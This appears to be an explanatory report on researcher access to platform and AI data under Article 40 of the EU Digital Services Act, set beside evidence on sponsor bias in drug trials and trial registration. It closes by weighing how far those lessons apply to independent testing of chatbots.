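Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The research must concern *systemic risks*, such as illegal content or harm to elections, minors or public health. Since 2023, researchers have been able to apply to the company under Article 40(12) for data that anyone can see on the service. Under Article 40(4), a national regulator decides whether researchers can access internal data. The detailed rules for internal data took effect on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025).

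An application for internal data goes through several stages, which Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act* sets out:

1. The researcher applies through an EU portal, either to her own country's regulator or to the one where the company is based, which is usually Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
2. If she applied at home, that regulator makes an initial assessment and passes the file on.
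3. The regulator in the company's country decides whether she qualifies, and if so sends the company a formal request.
4. The company can ask for changes, and the two sides can go to mediation.
5. The researcher gets the data under agreed terms, and the regulator can withdraw access if she stops meeting the conditions.

Applicants must be independent of commercial interests and have strong data security. They must also disclose their funding and commit to publishing their results, according to *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, a guide from the Croatian regulator HAKOM. They need not be based in the EU.

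The regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Matheson, an Irish law firm, mentions a report of one rejection. As of 16 September, nearly 11 months after the rules took effect, the regulators had still not approved any applications, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. However, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is already using this kind of access to study Google's AI summaries, although AlgorithmWatch's press release describes only a request.

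The right to public data has a longer record, and the Commission has enforced it. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking the Act, including €40 million for failures over researchers' access, according to *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026). X had accepted only 4.7% of requests. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) reports that the access X did offer matched a commercial plan anyone could buy for $5,000 or more a month. The Commission treated a wait of more than two months as unlawful delay. It also said that qualified researchers may collect public data automatically without asking first, even if a platform's terms forbid it, according to *Datenzugang ist kein Plattformprivileg, sondern ein Recht*, on the German site netzpolitik.org.

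Researchers can also go to court. On 17 February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International free access to its data until the end of June, to study risks to Hungary's election. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that the group had lost an earlier case over the German election because it waited too long to sue. A court order is much more useful to a researcher than a complaint to the company, but for a study like this one it has to come before the election.

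Even lawful access can give an incomplete view. Stravato Emes cites studies in which research APIs left out about half of what users saw on Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's main feed.

On 31 August 2026 the EU also brought ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act by designating it a very large search engine, because it can search the web. It must comply by January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive the designation. Violations can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide revenue (Search Engine Journal, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, 2026). The search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine think it is unsettled whether the designation fully covers ordinary chat, which often involves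 no search.

If it does, a medical school could use Article 40(4) to seek OpenAI's records, which could show how often real people describe an emergency to ChatGPT and what it tells them. The Mount Sinai study couldn't show this because its physicians invented their patients. The public-data rule is harder to apply because a chatbot writes each answer for one person, and it isn't clear that answers to a researcher's own prompts count as publicly accessible data. If they do, OpenAI might not be able to enforce its ban on automated collection against a qualified researcher in Europe. Neither rule gives anyone the model's weights or a version without safeguards. Testers who want those still need a developer to accept them, for example under the EU's Code of Practice.

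### Who pays for drug trials

Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products, and medical researchers have spent decades measuring the effect. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a 2017 update by Lundh and colleagues of a review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The update pooled 75 studies that had compared more than 8,000 trials by who paid for them. Industry-sponsored trials were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that an earlier version of the review, covering 48 papers, also found that sponsored studies were less likely to find harms. The 2017 estimate for harms was too imprecise to confirm this.

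Lundh and colleagues found the sponsored trials about as sound as the others on standard checks, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment, so sloppy methods don't explain the difference. A sponsor can still favor its drug by comparing it with a weak alternative, choosing a convenient outcome to measure or leaving an unfavorable trial unpublished. It may also fund the drugs most likely to work, so the 27% isn't a pure measure of bias.

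Recent trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 heavily cited trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Most of the 409 trials had published their full protocols, but their results favoured the sponsor about as often as those of the rest. Only five trials shared their data without further conditions.

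Drug regulators' files can reveal trial results that are missing from journals. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the US Food and Drug Administration's records of 74 antidepressant trials with the published literature. The agency had judged about half of the trials positive, but 94% of the published ones appeared positive, because companies had left most of the trials that were not positive unpublished or presented them as successes.

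Trial registration was meant to prevent this. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that were not registered before the first patient enrolled. A 2007 US law required registration of most drug trials after the earliest phase, and required sponsors to post the results of many of them. Outsiders can now see that a trial existed even if its results never appear, and can compare the outcome a company promised to measure with the one it reported.

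Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin studied 55 large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later, all 25 of which had been registered in advance. Registration probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because treatments had improved by then, making further gains harder to show. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found that only 41% of the trials legally required to post results had done so within the one-year deadline.

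### How far the comparison carries

An AI developer can change its product while outsiders are studying it. Anthropic did so with Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, much as Meta changed Facebook's feed in the middle of an experiment. Outsiders in both industries may also not know which records exist. METR's investigators got a fuller set of OpenAI's transcripts only after pointing out gaps, and the election researchers had a similar problem with network data.

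AI evaluators often publish under worse terms. Meta gave up any right to restrict the election findings, while several AI developers have kept the power to redact or approve what evaluators publish. Wagner still thought Meta's terms left the academics too dependent on the company, and his reasons apply more strongly to a researcher who needs a developer's approval to publish.

The companies' reasons for refusing access differ more. Social media researchers usually want records of what real people read and wrote, and a leak could expose those people. Most tests of a chatbot don't need anyone's personal data, since the researchers write the prompts. A developer therefore can't cite user privacy to refuse a study like Mount Sinai's, though it could if the researchers asked for real patients' conversations.

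Testing AI models carries a risk that hardly arises in studying a news feed. A reliable way to get instructions for a biological weapon from a model is dangerous to publish, and the special version of the model needed for the test is dangerous too. This justifies screening testers and delaying publication for a few subjects, but not for medical triage, political bias or bad legal advice.

AI researchers also need less help from companies to run experiments than social media researchers do. Anyone with an account can run a controlled comparison on a chatbot, as the Mount Sinai group did. Experiments on a social media feed generally require the platform's cooperation, according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from CSMaP, Tucker's research centre at New York University. Some researchers have got round this by using a browser extension to reorder the posts volunteers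 see on X.

Drugs are easier to study in one respect, because a pill has a fixed composition. A university can buy the same drug the sponsor tested and run its own trial, although that may take years and millions of dollars. The sponsor also has to submit its trials to a regulator before it can sell the drug, which is how Turner and colleagues found the unpublished ones. Testing a chatbot is much cheaper, but the model may change during the study, and no public register lists the safety tests its developer started and didn't report.
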